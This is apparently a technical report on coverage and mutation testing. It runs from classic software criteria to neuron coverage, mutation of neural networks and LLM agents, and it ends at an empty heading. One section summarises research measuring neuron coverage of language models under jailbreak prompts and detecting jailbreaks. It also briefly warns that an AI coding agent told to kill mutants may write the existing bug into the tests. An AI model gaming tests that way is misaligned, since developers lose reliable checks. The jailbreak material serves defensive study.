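# Coverage and Mutation Testing for LLM Agent Systems

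## What do coverage and mutation analysis measure in ordinary software?

Coverage analysis and mutation analysis are the two standard ways to judge a set of software tests. Coverage analysis measures the share of a program that the tests run, and mutation analysis counts how many small, deliberate faults they detect. Much of the theory behind both dates from the 1970s. Researchers have since adapted them to neural networks and, more recently, to systems in which a language model decides what to do next.

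Coverage and mutation analysis both help developers judge how good their tests are. When every test passes, the program may be correct, but the tests may also have missed the broken code, or run it without checking the result.

A *test suite* is the set of tests used to check a system. An *oracle* decides whether observed behaviour is correct. In ordinary code it is usually an assertion, a line in the test that compares the actual result with the expected one. An *adequacy criterion* is a rule for deciding whether a test suite has exercised a system enough. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, define it as a function C(p, s, t) that takes a program p, its specification s and a test suite t, and returns a number between 0 and 1. A team can turn this measurement into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold, such as 0.9.

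In the mid-1970s, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart looked for test criteria strong enough that a program would contain no errors if it passed a suite that met them. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon found that no computable criterion satisfies Goodenough and Gerhart's requirements, and turned to practical approximations, including all the criteria below.

### Coverage of a refund rule

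Suppose a shop refuses any refund over 100 dollars unless a manager has approved it. In Python the rule might look like this:

```python
def decide_refund(amount, approved):
    decision = "pay"
    if amount > 100 and not approved:
        decision = "refuse"
    return decision
```

A single test, a refund of 150 without approval, runs every line of this function. This achieves full *statement coverage* but doesn't test small refunds. *Branch coverage* requires the tests to take each decision both ways, so the tester adds a refund of 50 without approval, which the function should pay. Branch coverage is the stronger criterion because tests that take every branch also run every statement.

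It still misses a serious fault. If the programmer had forgotten `and not approved`, the function would refuse 150 and pay 50 as before, so both tests would pass. Neither test covers a large refund that a manager approved. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for aviation software, shows the same gap with the decision "A or B", which two tests can make true and false without B ever affecting the result.

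*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, closes that gap. A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" inside it, and a decision is the whole expression that the conditions make up. MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Starting from 150 without approval, the refund decision changes if only the amount drops to 50 or if only approval is added. Three tests are therefore enough: 150 without approval, 50 without approval, and 150 with approval, the test that catches the forgotten words.

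MC/DC is appealing because it can take far fewer tests than trying every combination of inputs. A decision with n independent inputs generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ for all combinations. The difference matters in aircraft software, where Boolean expressions can be long. In the software of five airborne units that Hayhurst and colleagues describe, two of about 20,000 expressions had 36 conditions or more. At 100 tests a second, all combinations of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years. Under DO-178B, the aviation guidance of the time, only the most critical class of software needed MC/DC, and branch or statement coverage was enough for the classes just below.

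*Path coverage* requires tests to take every route through the program. The refund function has only two routes, so the two branch tests already cover them. With a second, unrelated `if` after the first, two tests can still take every branch, but there are four routes. Ten such decisions in a row give 1,024 routes. A loop can make the number infinite, and then no finite test suite can achieve path coverage.

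Each item on a criterion's list (a statement, a branch, a path) is an *obligation*, and *structural coverage* is the share of obligations that the tests meet. Some obligations may be impossible to meet. Frankl and Weyuker (1988), in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, call a criterion applicable if every program has some set of tests that satisfies it, and observe that most path-based criteria are not applicable because some programs contain paths that no input can trigger. The usual fix is to count only the feasible obligations. But no general procedure can decide whether a given statement will ever run, so a team at 94% coverage may be unable to tell whether the other 6% is untested or unreachable.

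A larger weakness is that none of these figures depends on the oracle. Deleting every assertion from the refund tests would leave coverage at 100%. In *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits makes the main complaint that coverage measures execution, not verification. It cites a severe flaw in Arkis, a blockchain finance protocol, that would have let attackers drain funds. Coverage figures had given no sign of the flaw, but mutation testing exposed it.

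Code coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If the shop meant to refuse a second refund on the same order but the programmer forgot to implement that rule, tests could still cover every line of the function. The aviation guidance addresses this by having developers write tests from the requirements first, then use structural coverage to find code those tests never reached.

### Mutation of the same rule

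Mutation analysis measures fault detection more directly. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the test suite on them. The rule that produces a mutant is a *mutation operator*. A test *kills* a mutant if its result on the mutant differs from its result on the original program, and a mutant *survives* if no test kills it. *Mutation Testing Advances*, a survey by Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues (2017), gives five operators as the usual minimum. Three of them replace comparisons, logical connectives and arithmetic operators, respectively. The other two insert absolute values and unary operators such as "not" or a minus sign.

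The comparison mutation operator can change `amount > 100` in the refund function to `amount >= 100`. This mutant survives the two branch tests, despite their full branch coverage, because the original and the mutant behave the same for the amounts tested, 150 and 50. It also survives the three MC/DC tests. A test with a refund of exactly 100 and no approval kills it, because the original pays the refund and the mutant rejects it.

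Hayhurst and colleagues give the same advice when discussing coverage. For a requirement that something happen above an altitude of 2500, tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but they would still pass if the programmer had typed almost any other threshold in between. They recommend testing values just below, at and just above the boundary (2499, 2500 and 2501).

To write the new refund test, the developer has to know whether the shop requires approval for a refund of exactly 100. If the policy is "100 or more needs approval", the mutant is the correct program and the original has the bug. Trail of Bits warns that an AI coding agent told to kill surviving mutants may copy the program's present behaviour into the tests, bug included. A surviving mutant shows that the tests leave some behaviour unchecked, and the developer has to determine the correct behaviour from the requirements.

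Three things must happen for a kill:

1. The test reaches the fault, meaning that it runs the altered code.
2. The fault changes the program's state, the values it holds at that moment.
3. The change reaches something that the oracle checks.

A refund of 50 reaches the altered comparison, but the result is still false because 50 is neither over 100 nor at least 100. A refund of exactly 100 with a manager's approval makes the comparison true instead of false, but the function still pays because of the approval. Only a refund of exactly 100 without approval changes the output. Researchers call it a *weak* kill if the program's state differs immediately after the altered code runs, and a *strong* kill if the output differs. In this report, "kill" means a strong kill unless stated otherwise.

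The third step often fails because of the oracle. *Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) gives the example of a method that charges a customer's wallet for a month and marks the membership active. A mutant changes `<` to `<=`, so a customer whose balance has just reached zero loses the membership. The test still passes because it checks the balance and the returned value but never the membership.

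To see how common this is, they ran more than 43,000 mutants from ten open-source projects through 1.1 million test runs and compared the state of the original and mutated programs at fixed points. Once a test had run a fault, the state changed in 64.3% to 94.1% of cases, and 84.9% to 92.6% of those changes lasted to the end of the test. Many tests still passed. They estimated that the existing tests could have killed between 18.5% and 89.4% of the surviving mutants by checking state that was already wrong. Even at the low end of this very wide range, a fair number of the survivors could be killed with a better assertion, without a new input.

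### The mutation score and equivalent mutants

The *mutation score* is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that could be killed. Zhu and colleagues write it as S = D / (M − E). Here D counts the mutants that the tests killed, and M counts every mutant the tool made. E counts the *equivalent mutants*, which behave exactly like the original program on every input.

This example uses five mutants of the refund function. One of them replaces `amount` with its absolute value. If the shop's system never passes a negative amount, this change has no effect and the mutant is equivalent, which leaves four to kill. The table adds the tests one at a time.

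| Test added | Coverage the suite now reaches | Mutant that the new test kills | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, not approved | every statement | `>` becomes `<` | 1/4 |
| 50, not approved | every branch | `and` becomes `or` | 2/4 |
| 150, approved | MC/DC | `and not approved` disappears | 3/4 |
| 100, not approved | no change | `>` becomes `>=` | 4/4 |

The steps are this even only because the example uses hand-picked mutants. A real tool produces many more, and many of them are redundant, meaning that any test that kills one also kills several others. Papadakis and colleagues warn that redundant mutants inflate the score and make it hard to interpret. A score of 80% on one list of mutants may not mean the same as 80% on another.

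Equivalent mutants cause a different problem, since someone has to find them before computing the score. A tester who missed the one above would report 4/5 and look for a test that cannot exist. Some equivalent mutants are easy to spot, such as Trail of Bits' example of changing `x > 0` to `x != 0` where x can never be negative. In general, though, equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program and mutant.

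If a procedure could decide whether any mutant is equivalent to its original program, it could also detect unreachable code in any program. Replacing a statement with one that stops the run with a unique error message produces a mutant that is equivalent to the original exactly when no input can reach that statement. Detecting unreachable code in every program is known to be impossible, so no such procedure exists.

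Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) conclude in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that no automatic method can always generate tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant, unless the programs under consideration are restricted. Such a method would make it possible to decide equivalence by running both programs on the tests and seeing whether they agree, and equivalence can't be decided in general.

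In practice, people inspect the surviving mutants by hand or accept some error. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which 8.8% of mutants were equivalent on average, and they count examining survivors among the method's main burdens. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) leave equivalent mutants in the denominator on the ground that their share is usually negligible. This makes the score too low, by an amount that depends on the mutation operators.

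The other drawback is computing time. Each mutant may need its own run of the test suite, and early estimates put the number of mutants at roughly the square of the number of lines. Trail of Bits calculates that running a five-minute suite on 1,000 mutants would take 83 hours.

### The two founding assumptions

The founders of mutation analysis gave two reasons why killing simple mutants, such as a changed comparison sign, matters even though real bugs are often messier.

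The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write programs that are only a small change away from being correct. The *coupling effect* is the assumption that tests which detect simple faults also detect most complex ones. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) named the coupling effect and proposed using it to save work in testing.

Budd and colleagues show how the two assumptions fit together. By the first assumption, at least one program close to the one under test is correct. If the program under test passes all its tests, and every nearby program that behaves differently fails at least one, then the tests have ruled out the alternatives and the program under test must be correct. There are far too many nearby programs to check, so testers check only the simplest mutants and rely on the coupling effect to cover the rest.

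The coupling effect is a theorem for some very restricted kinds of program. Budd and his co-authors proved it for decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the actions that follow from each, provided, among other requirements, that no two rules lead to the same set of actions. They also showed that the result can fail without this requirement. Two tables with four conditions can agree on eight inputs that kill every mutant of one of them, yet differ on a ninth.

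Support for the coupling effect in ordinary programs is empirical. In their survey, Zhu and colleagues describe experiments by Jeff Offutt in which tests written to kill mutants with one fault were also very good at killing mutants with two, but they note that the relationship between such double mutants and complex faults remains unclear. According to *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021), several rigorous studies have since confirmed the coupling effect, but the evidence on the competent programmer hypothesis is inconclusive. How well mutation scores predict the detection of real faults is a separate empirical question.

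### What changes with an LLM agent

An *LLM agent* is a large language model (LLM) with instructions and tools that chooses its own next action. A shop's agent might answer customers, using one tool to look up orders and another to issue refunds. The model only receives and produces text. Ordinary code around it, called the *harness*, assembles the instructions, the conversation and the tool descriptions into the model's input. The harness then reads the output, runs any tool the model requested, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it. In larger systems, one agent can also pass a task to another, which is called a *handoff*. The *trace* is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, handoffs and results in one run.

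If the refund rule is an `if` statement in the harness, everything above still applies. Often the rule is instead a sentence in the instructions, such as "do not refund more than 100 dollars without a manager's approval", and then four assumptions may no longer hold. The first is that the program text is readable. The sentence has no branch to cover, and the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line. The second is that the parts to cover form a finite list. A parser can list every branch in a function, but the possible conversations and sequences of tool calls have no natural end. The third is that runs are repeatable. Du and colleagues ran each original test ten times and excluded the inconsistent ones, but an agent may refuse a refund in one run and ask for the order number in the next with no fault injected, so a mutant can look dead by chance (a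 *false kill*). The fourth is that there is a clear oracle. An assertion can check whether the refund function returns "pay" or "refuse", but an agent may phrase a refusal in many acceptable ways, or refuse politely after it has already sent the money.

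## Does neuron coverage show how well a network has been tested?

A neural network runs on ordinary code, but line coverage of that code means little because a few inputs can run all of it. The code multiplies the input by stored numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results and passes them on, in the same way for every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured line coverage on fifteen networks that recognised digits or objects, detected malicious files or steered a car. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in all fifteen, and for most of the networks a single input was enough.

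A network stores what it has learned in its weights, which come from training data and not from a programmer. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. Their measure, *neuron coverage*, led to finer criteria, several of which researchers have since tried on language models. There is only weak evidence that a high score means good testing.

### Neurons in place of lines

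A *neuron* is a small computing unit that takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to that sum. The result is the neuron's *activation*. A neuron with zero activation has no influence on the next layer, so Pei and colleagues treated a neuron with a high activation like a line of code that has run.

For a test suite T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

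NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x", but the text and the experiments use "at least one".)

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and two tests produce these activations:

| | Neuron a | Neuron b | Neuron c | Neuron d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
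| Test 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first test covers neuron a and the second adds b, so coverage is 50%. For the same tests and network, coverage is 75% with a threshold of 0.25 and 25% with a threshold of 0.75.

Pei and colleagues found some evidence that neuron coverage tracks how varied the inputs are. In a digit recogniser with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared only 46. Ten inputs gave 100% line coverage but never more than 34% neuron coverage, so neuron coverage could still increase after line coverage had reached its maximum.

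They then used neuron coverage to generate tests. Their tool alters an input step by step, searching for a version that activates an unused neuron and makes one network disagree with others trained for the same task. Disagreement serves as the test oracle because at least one of the networks must be wrong. In one case, darkening a road image made a driving network turn right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

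The same experiments gave early evidence that a test set can reach full neuron coverage and still miss disagreements between networks. The standard test set for the networks that detect malicious PDF files already reached 100% neuron coverage. Starting from 2,000 files from that set, the tool still found between 789 and 1,253 disagreements for each of the three networks.

### Finer criteria

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) added several criteria to the list of obligations. Some use the range between each neuron's lowest and highest activation over the training data. *K-multisection coverage* divides this range into k equal sections and requires the tests to reach each one. Other criteria count activations outside the range or are based on which neurons are the most active in their layer. The table applies these criteria to the two tests above, assuming that every neuron's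 training range is 0 to 1.

| Criterion | What the tests have to reach | Result for the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | Each neuron above the threshold | 2 of 4 |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 4 | Each quarter of each neuron's range | 6 of 16 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | A value below and a value above each range | 0 of 8 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | A value above each range | 0 of 4 |
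| Top-2 neuron coverage | Each neuron among the two most active in its layer | 3 of 4 |
| Top-2 neuron patterns | Different sets of most active neurons (a count, not a share) | 2 |

Ma and colleagues tested whether these criteria respond to faults by adding 10,000 *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them, to 10,000 ordinary digit images. In one small network, multisection coverage with k = 10,000 rose from 39.7% to 52.3%, and boundary coverage rose from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But the combined set was twice as large, and adding images can raise these scores whether or not the images expose a fault.

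In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Youcheng Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, an aviation criterion that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision on its own. Their version, *sign-sign coverage*, treats a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Covering one such pair takes two inputs. Changing from one input to the other must switch both neurons between active and inactive without switching any other neuron in the first layer. Two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 pairs to cover. Sun and colleagues proved that neuron coverage is a weaker criterion than sign-sign coverage.

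In 2019, Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed a different measure, *surprise adequacy*, which is how far a test's activations are from those the network produced on its training data. One version finds the training input with the closest activations to the test's among those of the same predicted class. It then divides the distance between the two by the distance from that training input to the nearest training input of another class. A high value means that the test is unlike the training data or lies near the border between classes.

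Surprise adequacy is a score for one input and has no upper limit. To turn it into *surprise coverage*, the tester chooses a lower and an upper bound and divides the range between them into equal buckets. With bounds of 0 and 2 and four buckets, tests that score 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 fill two buckets, so coverage is 50%. By this measure, a good suite contains familiar, somewhat unusual and very unusual inputs. That is a sensible aim, although the percentage depends on the bounds and the number of buckets.

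### What happens when coverage goes up

All these criteria are based on the assumption that a suite with higher coverage is better at finding faults. Li and colleagues questioned this in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, but natural inputs were very sparse there. A search built to find adversarial examples will therefore succeed almost anywhere in that space, whether or not it reaches new regions. They argued that the fault detection reported in earlier work probably came from this kind of search rather than from high coverage.

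In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger experiment. They started with sets of 100 images, balanced across the classes, and altered them with one of two standard methods for making adversarial examples. To push more neurons over the threshold, they added a term to the optimisation that rewards even activation across a layer. They varied the strength of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites for eight networks that classified digits, classified photographs or steered a car. The suites were all the same size, so size could not explain the differences between them.

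For each combination of network, attack method and threshold, the researchers calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of altered images that fooled the network. They used four thresholds, which gave 64 correlations in total. If coverage were a reliable guide, most of these should have been strongly positive, which they defined as 0.7 or more. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative.

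Both strong positive results came from the same network and attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67. The threshold also greatly affected coverage itself, with the unaltered images covering an average of 85.6% of neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

Raising coverage also tended to make the images look less natural, and it often made the networks' answers less varied. In one test with 30 images of each digit, raising neuron coverage by about 40% led the network to label 45% of all the images as an 8. Images of an 8 already tended to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so turning other digits into 8s was an easy way to raise coverage.

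Harel-Canada and colleagues illustrate part of the problem with two imaginary neurons in a driving network, one that detects vehicles and one that detects stop signs. A single photograph containing both covers both neurons, so a test suite can cover them without ever including a stop sign on an empty road. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons, but one pattern, with every neuron active, is enough for full neuron coverage. This is similar to the difference between branch and path coverage in ordinary code. Unlike the imaginary neurons, real ones often respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars.

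A weakness of the experiment is that the term for raising coverage competes with the attack. The attack's average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% with the term at its strongest, and some of the negative correlations may reflect that competition. The results are therefore strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about test suites collected in other ways, and Harel-Canada and colleagues do not claim that the measure is useless.

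Retraining experiments support the same conclusion. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Yan and colleagues generated tests with a coverage-guided tool and retrained networks on them. Coverage rose, but the networks' quality did not. An ordinary attack method that ignores coverage was more effective.

### A criterion without thresholds

Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues accepted much of this criticism in 2023 and tried to design a better criterion. They argued that thresholds and sections divide continuous activations arbitrarily, and that most criteria treat neurons as independent even though they work together. Their criterion, *Neural Coverage* (NLC), measures how widely activations spread and how they vary together.

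For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its activation over the test suite. For a layer of m neurons, it is the average absolute value of the entries in the covariance matrix, a table that contains each neuron's variance and the covariance of every pair. The score for the network is the sum over its layers:

NLC = Σₗ (1 / mₗ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

NLC doesn't require choosing a threshold. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, it ranked test suites and guided the generation of new inputs better than earlier criteria did.

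Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Their main objection is that adding tests to a suite can lower its score. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also devised surprise adequacy, a competitor to NLC, but anyone can check the objection with arithmetic. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, which lowers the score.

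To fix this, Yuan and colleagues ignore any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and stays there, but if +5 and −5 come first, it goes to 25 and then to 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84% to 10.42%, depending on the network and dataset.

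NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to say that a suite is 80% complete. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, although Yuan and colleagues wanted to include every layer.

NLC answers the complaint about thresholds and takes some account of how neurons work together, but a higher score may still not mean that a suite finds more faults. Yuan and colleagues tested this partly by assuming which suites were better and checking whether NLC ranked them that way. They assumed, for example, that ordinary images should score higher than images with adversarial changes too weak to fool the network. Kim and colleagues compared two such suites on 101 networks with deliberately injected faults, and the ordinary images detected 44 of the faults while the altered ones detected 46. The difference is tiny, but it doesn't support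 the assumed ranking. Kim and colleagues do accept that NLC could help guide automatic test generation.

### Neuron coverage in language models

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to four open models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They looked at *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse.

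K-multisection, boundary and surprise coverage were impractical for language models because they need activations from the training data. Storing one model's internal states for 8,000 queries, which amounted to 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes. Zhou and colleagues kept five criteria that don't need these activations: neuron coverage, the two top-k measures, NLC and *TensorFuzz coverage*, which groups similar activations into clusters and counts the clusters.

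They began with 1,500 ordinary queries and added either 500 paraphrases of those queries or 500 jailbreak attempts. Under a useful criterion, the coverage score should rise very little for the paraphrases and much more for the attacks. The table shows the average increase relative to the original score for the models' attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text.

| Criterion | 500 paraphrases added | 500 attacks added |
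|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.16% | 15.23% |
| Top-10 neuron coverage | 7.50% | 17.37% |
| Top-1 neuron patterns | 33.02% | 32.99% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | 24.09% | 45.88% |
| NLC | 2.77% | 44.03% |

Top-1 patterns fail here because almost every query produces a new pattern. The criterion does little more than count queries, so adding 500 queries to 1,500 raises it by about a third. NLC does very well on average, but its results vary widely between models. The attacks raised it by 108.73% in the smallest model and by 5.07% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zhou and colleagues preferred neuron coverage and top-10 coverage, which were more consistent, although they had to set the neuron coverage threshold separately for each model, at values from 0.1 to 50.

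The increase in neuron coverage may be a response to unusual text as much as to a failure of the model. Two of the four models had no safety training, so they had little refusal behaviour for a jailbreak to overcome. Coverage rose in those models too, and one of them, Pythia-12B, had the largest increase, at 24.07%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in attack prompts may be part of the reason.

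Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each block of the model. It was right 93.61% of the time on average across three models, compared with less than 50% for filters that look for improbable text. On Pythia-12B, however, it wrongly flagged about 18% of ordinary questions as attacks when they came from a dataset it had not seen in training. In another experiment, they used the increase in coverage from each query to separate redundant tests from ones worth running first, with average accuracy between 83.6% and 90.6%.

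These applications require only that unusual inputs activate the model differently from familiar ones. Certifying that a test suite is sufficient is much harder, because the tester has to know that the part of the model it leaves unexercised is small or unimportant. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the 1,500 ordinary queries covered 51% of the attention-layer neurons. A developer who finds an uncovered branch in a refund function can read it and write the missing test, but nobody can inspect the other 49% of those neurons and tell which customer requests would activate them, or whether any should.

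*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that even full neuron coverage can only show that the tests exercised features the model learned in training. If the training data left out something important, the model may have no neurons for it, and a test set with the same omission can still get a high score. For example, if a support model never learned about a certain kind of refund fraud, tests that contain no fraud of that kind could still cover every neuron. Code coverage similarly can't detect a rule that the programmer forgot to write.

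Zhou and colleagues got their clearest results at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the query, before the model had written anything. The difference between attacks and paraphrases shrank as the larger models generated up to ten more tokens. An agent may write thousands of tokens and call several tools before it makes a mistake, so a measurement taken at the end of the first request cannot show which later situations the tests reached.

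Many teams cannot measure neuron coverage, because companies that host models normally give testers the output but not the activations. A team could measure coverage on an open model and run the same tests on the hosted one, but the score would describe only the open model, which has different neurons and weights. The team can still record behaviour outside the model, such as which tools the agent called and which agents received a handoff.

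## How are trained models and earlier software agents mutated?

A mutation tool for ordinary code changes the program text. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, so a tool can inject a fault before or after training. A fault in the training data or training code requires training a new network to produce the mutant, while a fault injected into the trained network takes effect at once.

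### Faults before and after training

Two tools introduced these mutations in 2018. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) defines eight operators to apply before training and eight to apply after it. MuNN (Shen and colleagues) changes only trained networks, for example by deleting neurons or altering weights. The table also includes some operators from later tools.

| When | What changes | Examples |
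|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data | Delete, duplicate or mislabel examples |
| Before training | Training code and settings | Remove a layer, train for fewer rounds |
| After training | Weights | Add random noise, shuffle one neuron's weights |
| After training | Neurons and layers | Cut off a neuron, duplicate a layer |

An ordinary mutation tool does poorly on training code, which is short and consists mostly of settings and library calls. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, Jahangirova and Tonella (2019) ran one on five training programs and got 389 mutants, of which 176 crashed or failed to run. They analysed another 145, and their largest test sets killed only 50 of them.

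Ma and colleagues designed their operators to measure tests and did not try to imitate human mistakes. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) bases its operators on mistakes developers had made, taken from three studies of faults in deep learning systems. Those studies drew on programmers' forum posts, code repositories and interviews. *DeepCrime* leaves out faults that always cause a crash, since any test would notice them. It defines 35 operators and implements 24 of them, all applied before training.

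One DeepCrime operator deletes part of the training data to imitate a developer collecting too little. For a digit recogniser with 60,000 training images, deleting 10% removes about 600 images of each digit, and the unchanged training code then runs on the other 54,000. No test set can detect the fault if the deletion is too small, and every test set can if it is too large, so DeepCrime searches for the smallest deletion that the tests can detect. It tries the largest deletion first, then the middle of the range, and keeps halving the range, trying a smaller deletion when the tests detect the fault and a larger one when they don't.

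*Gaussian fuzzing*, one of DeepMutation's operators, replaces a weight w in a trained network with a random number from a normal distribution centred on w. The tester chooses the standard deviation σ. If w is 0.8 and σ is 0.1, the new weight will be between 0.5 and 1.1 in 99.7% of cases. Ma and colleagues applied this to 1% of a network's weights. Developers don't make this kind of mistake, but the mutant takes only moments to create.

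### Why retraining broke the old kill rule

DeepMutation's kill rule stays close to the one for ordinary code. The tester keeps the test inputs that the original network classifies correctly, and the tests kill a mutant if it gets at least one of them wrong. A large test set kills almost everything under this rule, so Ma and colleagues count classes as well:

score = (classes killed, added up over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

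If a test set kills 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 of the ten digit classes in five mutants respectively, the score is 25/50, or 0.5. In the experiments, test sets spread evenly over the classes always scored higher than sets drawn mostly from one class. Counting classes favours the even sets, but the mutants' average error rate, which ignores classes, was also higher on them.

The rule assumes that any wrong answer comes from the injected fault. But training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so the same code and data produce a different network each time. According to *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, Pham and colleagues trained six popular networks on three datasets and found accuracy differences of around 10% between identical training runs.

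An experiment in *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) happens to isolate the effect of retraining. Some networks contain dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training and do nothing afterwards, so removing one from a trained network creates an equivalent mutant. Kim and colleagues made 20 of these mutants from a single trained digit recogniser, and all 20 got the same training images right. They then made one mutant from each of 20 recognisers trained separately with the same code. On about 600 of the 60,000 images (0.99%), some of these mutants were right and others wrong. Removing the layer had no effect, so retraining caused all of these differences, but a rule that requires only one wrong answer would count them as kills.

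### The statistical kill

Jahangirova and Tonella proposed comparing two groups of networks instead of two single networks:

1. Train the original program and the mutated one many times each (20 or 25 times in their experiments).
2. Measure the accuracy of every network on the test set.
3. Count the mutant as killed if the difference between the groups has a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.2.

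The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation within the groups. DeepCrime uses the same rule with 20 trainings and a minimum effect size of 0.5.

Even the higher minimum can be a very small difference in practice. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) includes a digit recogniser whose accuracy over repeated trainings averaged 99.15%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. An effect size of 0.5 is then 0.03 points, or three images out of 10,000. With 20 trainings in each group, the p-value condition requires a larger difference, but about four images is still enough if the mutant's accuracy varies as much as the original's. A statistical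 kill is therefore evidence of a shift in average accuracy on the test set, but the shift may be too small for any user to notice.

Jahangirova and Tonella tried the statistical rule on 23,760 mutants of five systems and compared it with a simpler one, which counts a mutant as killed if accuracy drops by more than 1%, 5% or 10%. The simpler rule gives a separate result for each run, and the results often conflicted. One mutant of a digit recogniser, in which some neurons' outputs were inverted, counted as killed in 84% of runs at the 1% threshold and in 36% at the 5% threshold. When they deleted 75% of the training images of one digit, the mutant counted as killed under the statistical rule but not at any of the thresholds in any run.

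Their mutation score also differed between test sets that had similar neuron coverage. For one digit recogniser, a tenfold increase in the number of tests raised neuron coverage from 51% to 53% and the mutation score from 54% to 76%. Coverage was 53% for both the images that were easy for the network and those that were difficult, but the mutation score was 33% for the easy images and 70% for the difficult ones. However, for one of the four networks in this comparison, ten times as many tests lowered the mutation score from 65% to 57%.

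The score is less useful for improving the tests. When a mutant that changes `>` to `>=` survives in ordinary code, the tester can see that a test at the boundary is missing. Jahangirova and Tonella point out that a surviving mutant with a different activation function gives no hint about which images to add.

Equivalent mutants also need a new treatment. DeepCrime excludes any mutant that the training data cannot kill, because a network should be most sensitive to the examples it learned from. For an operator that deletes training data, suppose the training data kills every mutant with 5% to 99% deleted, while the test set kills only those with at least 25% deleted. The operator's score is (99 − 25) / (99 − 5), or 0.79.

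To check whether mutation scores differ between good and poor tests, Humbatova and colleagues weakened a digit test set by keeping only the images on which the network was fully confident. DeepCrime's score fell from 1.00 to 0.12. The score from DeepMutation++, an extension of DeepMutation that changes only finished networks, changed little, from 0.059 to 0.051. They suggest that DeepCrime's realistic faults and mutation before training explain the difference. But the two tools also calculate their scores differently, which may account for part of it. Kim and colleagues applied DeepCrime's scoring to tuned versions of the DeepMutation++ operators on the same digit task. With the weaker tests, the relative drop in score was still only 0.29% for weight shuffling, but it was 96.78% for Gaussian fuzzing.

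### How stable is a statistical verdict?

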